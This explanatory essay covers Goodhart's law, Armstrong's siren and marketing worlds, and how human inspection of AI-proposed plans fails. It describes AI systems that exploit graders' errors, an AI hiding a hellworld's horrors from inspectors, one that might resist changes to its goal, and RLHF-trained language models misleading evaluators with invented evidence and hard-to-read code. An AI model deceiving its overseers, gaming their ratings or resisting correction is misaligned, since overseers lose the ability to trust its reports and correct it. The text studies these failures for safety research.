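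### Putting the uncertainty into the goal

By 2019, Armstrong was exploring a different approach, in which the AI optimises but takes into account that its goal may be wrong. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) contrasts AIs with employees. A company's owners can't measure success directly, so they reward managers for the share price and have to watch for abuse. An AI's goal is its own motivation, so it doesn't have to be easy to measure. Its designers can therefore give it their best guess at the right goal and an account of how that guess might be wrong.

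Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses one point per turn. If its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes the vases. Suppose it instead treats the baby as one example of something valuable. From other examples, it estimates that people value about one in six unknown objects, each at a tenth of the value of a baby. It then chooses a nine-turn route that crosses two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

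The designers may also be overconfident. In Armstrong's example, people first say they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, and stop there, though in hindsight they value one in three. A robot that notices this pattern of underestimates can go straight to one in three, and will then risk crushing only one unknown object.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the 2019 post, asked how the AI would discover an uncertainty that its designers had left out completely. For example, they might be certain that some kind of computation is neither good nor bad when it is in fact terrible. Armstrong admitted that the last part of the proposal was underdeveloped. Wei Dai also worried that an AI that never resolved its uncertainty would waste enormous resources on things people don't value, and might resist attempts to change its goal. In that case, most of the safety would have to come from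 corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Armstrong thought the waste could be acceptable if it avoided disaster, especially if extra resources add less and less to what people value.

Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that even very general knowledge about Goodhart's law can change what an AI should do. Suppose an AI knows its proxy differs from the true goal, but considers every possible error and its opposite equally likely. The errors cancel out, so it maximises the proxy. Suppose it also learns that maximising the proxy would be worse for the true goal than following some default plan. This rules out many of the possible errors, and the rest no longer cancel. The AI should now maximise the proxy plus the average of the remaining errors, which generally leads to a different plan.

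A commenter objected that the AI could find another plan with a very high proxy score that it had not been warned about. Armstrong conceded that "you can't get too much work from a single bit of information". Another commenter showed that the warning gives little help in deciding when to stop. In the example, the true goal is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x + y can be at most 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, the true goal is 22. Raising x to 10 improves it to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and leaves only 20. Without a limit on x + y, raising x would always help, and an agent that sees only x cannot tell which case it is in.

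*When Goodharting is optimal* goes further and argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is the right choice. In its example, a robot doesn't know whether the real reward is at the left or right end of a track. If left is slightly more likely, the robot should go left and stay there, since moving back and forth wastes time. Armstrong argues that this outcome seems wrong because the example leaves out things people know about their values, in particular that they have diminishing returns, so doubling the friendship in a universe would not make up for removing all the fun.

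Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources for apples and bananas, and is 60 percent sure that only bananas matter and 40 percent sure that only apples do. If value grows in proportion to the amount of fruit, it should produce 100 bananas and no apples. If value grows with the square root of the amount, the AI still maximises, but the best plan is no longer extreme: about 69 bananas and 31 apples.

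Armstrong concludes that people need not be unduly afraid of Goodhart effects if the AI meets four conditions. It must weigh all the candidate goals by their probability instead of following only the likeliest. It must put them on a common scale so that goals that are easy to satisfy don't dominate. It must take diminishing returns into account. Finally, the candidates must include the ideal goal, and the AI must not treat that goal as unlikely just because it is complicated. Armstrong considers this last condition the hardest to guarantee. A search that ranks worlds only by the inspection criteria fails it because the only goal considered is a proxy.

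A later commenter on the 2014 thread asked whether Armstrong now saw siren and marketing worlds as a warning against *naive* optimisation rather than all optimisation. Armstrong largely agreed, but added that "some anti-optimising pressure might still be useful". Such pressure could help with an error like the one Wei Dai described, because an AI that is certain of something false has no uncertainty to make it cautious.

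## Can better inspection or a different AI design avoid the problem?

Searching less doesn't make the inspectors harder to fool. People could instead improve the inspection until it can handle whatever the search finds. Christiano had this in mind when he asked, under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, but an excellent evaluation requires people to have more or less solved the problem of specifying their values.

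The reply was that neither requires an AI if the process is hypothetical and only defines "good". Nobody has to run Christiano's virtual human, so a designer can give the virtual judges as much computing power as any search. This answers part of Armstrong's point, but computing power only helps judges apply the standards they already have. If a long chain of arguments would mislead them, more time to think also gives them more time to follow it.

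Evaluation is also harder than search, because a mistake about any one of the worlds found can be enough to ruin the search. If the evaluator mistakenly scores one bad world in a billion above every good one, a search of a trillion random worlds will find about a thousand such worlds, and one of them will win. A reasonable chance of avoiding this would require an error rate below about one in a trillion, and that limit would fall in proportion as the search grew.

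Commenters in the 2014 thread suggested two improvements to the inspection. One was meant to detect Armstrong's puppets, which behave like happy people while a superintelligence controls them. If the AI had to submit its designs in an open format, people or other AIs could examine how the inhabitants work and see whether they are free. This is better than only watching how they behave, but it requires someone who can tell a person from a puppet by reading the design.

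The other was to upload the brain of someone who understands liberty, such as a philosophy student, and forbid the AI to do anything the simulated student thinks violates it. Armstrong was uncomfortable with this because of the first-year philosophy students he had met. He thought people could probably make an AI follow such a consultant, but that defining an acceptable way to question one would be very hard. An AI that chooses the questions can pick ones that produce the answer it needs.

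### Harm too complex to describe

In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asks whether a world could be terrible in a way that nobody could explain to people. A hellworld is a world of very low value by human standards, perhaps one full of tortured simulations. An AI can describe only a finite number of things to a person, and far fewer without changing the person's values. A powerful AI that wanted to build a hellworld could put the horrible parts beyond that limit, and there is no reason to think all the worlds beyond it are good.

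A commenter asked why the limit on changing people's values should rule out so much. The reply was to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without any change in values. The commenter thought the lecture would mainly change the things people want as means to their ends. The next reply was that in many areas people have no fixed ends until someone presents them with the problem, and that the ends they then adopt often depend on the wording. If so, a long explanation of a world would help create the standard by which people judge it.

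Armstrong then adds a second AI, which is powerful, shares people's goals or accepts their correction, and always speaks in a way that increases their understanding. It could at least tell them that they are looking at an indescribable hellworld. Armstrong argues that it could do better:

1. A hellworld is a world that violates human values, which are incomplete and changeable.
2. For "hellworld" to mean anything, there must be some procedure for establishing what those values are, such as finding the ones that stay constant or working out what people would want after reflection.
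3. The AI can therefore say which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value.

If people don't agree on one procedure, the AI can list the plausible ones and say which would count the world as a hellworld. Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible by definition for a world to violate human values in a way that nobody could ever summarise, because those values come from humans.

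One commenter imagined a world that looks like the present one, except that animals and people who cannot speak feel pain infinitely worse than any known on Earth. Armstrong pointed out that the commenter had just described it. The harm is easy to describe, but ordinary inspection would not detect it. Another commenter suggested checking a world for suffering without first working out all of human values. That would be easier, but might still be impossible if a superintelligence had hidden the suffering.

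The difficulty is therefore to build an AI that detects the harm and reports it honestly. Armstrong's heading "Trustworthy debate is FAI complete" means that people who could build such an AI would probably have solved the problem of friendly AI already. A commenter suggested that less trust might be needed if an AI could pick out the facts that show a world is bad. A mathematical proof is a similar kind of summary, which anyone can check without trusting its author. But a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has one for "this world contains no terrible suffering".

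On a stronger view, indescribable hellworlds cannot exist. If a world still seems fine after people have studied it with the best tools and thought about it at length, it is unclear what would make it bad. By the same reasoning, a future that still seems awful after such study is not secretly wonderful. One objection is that people may lack a concept they need. Inspectors who had never heard of infection, for example, could tour a filthy hospital and find nothing wrong. Even if this view is correct, it does not rule out siren worlds, because they only have to pass the inspection people actually carry out.

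Honesty may not be enough either. Charlie Steiner (2023) argues in *How to solve deception and still fail* that an AI trained on plenty of human feedback can produce a bad plan that people approve of, even if the plan is not deceptive in the narrow sense. An AI that never says anything false still chooses which plans to propose. If it has learned to choose plans people approve of, some of them will be plans that people misjudge even though the AI has told them nothing false.

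### An AI that does not aim for approval

Another criticism is that the design itself creates the problem. Many proposed AIs have one part that suggests plans and another that grades them. If the first part is built only to get high grades, then the better it works, the harder it searches for plans that the grader overrates. Simpler goals don't help much. Even if the goal is only to move a strawberry, the method for grading plans will have flaws, and an AI that can choose from every possible plan will find them.

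Critics of this design compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other about doing whatever the mother would rate as hard work. They behave alike while the mother is cleverer than they are. As the second child learns what else affects her ratings, it may eventually find a speech that earns a higher rating than any amount of study. The first child could give the same speech but has no reason to, because the speech would not get any work done.

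These critics propose building AIs that, like the first child, use their values to decide what to think about and do, rather than searching for whatever scores highest. They also reject some forms of indirect normativity, because an AI that maximises the verdict of an idealised judge has the second child's motives, however wise the judge is.

One objection is that nobody knows how to produce the first child. Training might instead produce a child who values difficulty and takes harder and harder courses while getting worse and worse grades. Similarly, an AI whose trainers sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds may come to value the pictures. Defenders of grading add that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular AI cannot exploit its errors.

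The critics answer that an AI with slightly wrong values doesn't look for errors in those values, whereas an AI that seeks a grader's approval benefits from finding the grader's errors. How much this difference matters depends on how rare the errors are. If human judgment fails only on a few strange worlds, an AI that doesn't look for them will probably never propose one. But if the AI has learned to value pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds, the error will affect its ordinary decisions without any search.

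Training can also create the same pressure in an AI that has no interest in approval. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how this happens. People rate an AI's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Some outputs look good but are bad, at first by accident. Training rewards these too, and over time it turns accidental misrepresentation into increasingly sophisticated deception. Because the training process does the searching, a different kind of AI avoids the problem only if its training does not depend on ratings the AI can learn to exploit.

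A commenter in the 2014 thread questioned whether people should be choosing among finished worlds, and suggested criteria such as corrigibility, low impact and a preference for reversible actions. This would relax one of Armstrong's harshest assumptions, that a single approval settles the future. If people can undo a step, they can learn from its actual results as well as from predictions. But they would need a reliable way to tell which actions are reversible, and the commenter wasn't sure they had one.

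### Language models trained on human ratings

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model's answers better or only more convincing.

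Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

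Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely changed. The table shows the rise in approval in percentage points, the evaluators' error rates before and after RLHF, and how often they accepted wrong outputs.

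| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluators wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the evaluators did worse than chance. They tried at least as hard after RLHF as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

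Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in that paper's setup. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained saw so little of the passage that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer, according to a check with another language model. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

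Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with general ratings, using a newer model that reasoned step by step and showing both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50 percent in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, so training was nearly useless rather than harmful.

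This is strong evidence that the original results exaggerate what ordinary RLHF does. How much they exaggerate is unclear, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also traces misbehaviour to what the reward leaves out. Its models were trained to persuade, and the reward for changing beliefs did not specify how they should do it.

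The correction makes the experiments more relevant to Armstrong's argument in one respect. The models learned to answer correctly when they had the passage, but not when they didn't. People who inspect a future are closer to the second case, because they see answers to a limited number of questions about a world that doesn't exist yet and have no complete text to check those answers against. Wen and colleagues' readers were in a similar position, since they could read only about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes.

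The experiments are otherwise far from a search through all possible futures. They used small models, and the training applied much less pressure than an exhaustive search would. The worst outcome was a wrong answer or a faulty program. The experiments show that approval can rise while quality stays the same, which is the weaker half of Armstrong's claim, but they don't show that the output with the highest approval would be terrible.

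### Can AI help people judge?

If people can't inspect a future well enough alone, they might ask AI systems to criticise it, test it or debate its merits. In 2024, Wen and colleagues recommended research on such help, but noted that most studies of it had not used subtle, misleading errors. A more basic question is whether AI systems judge well when no answer key exists.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this for AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Almost all the models were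 within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how directly each one answered it. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

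The human figures also matter for Armstrong's inspectors. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time. After discussion, and counting only the judgments they felt strongly confident about, they agreed 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent by also dropping pairs whose scores were close. Better procedures can therefore make human judgment more consistent, but experts who agree can still be wrong, and an AI that matched them perfectly would share any mistakes they had in common. The model that wrote the proposals also wasn't rewarded for winning these judges over, so the judges had an easier task than the inspectors of a marketing world would.
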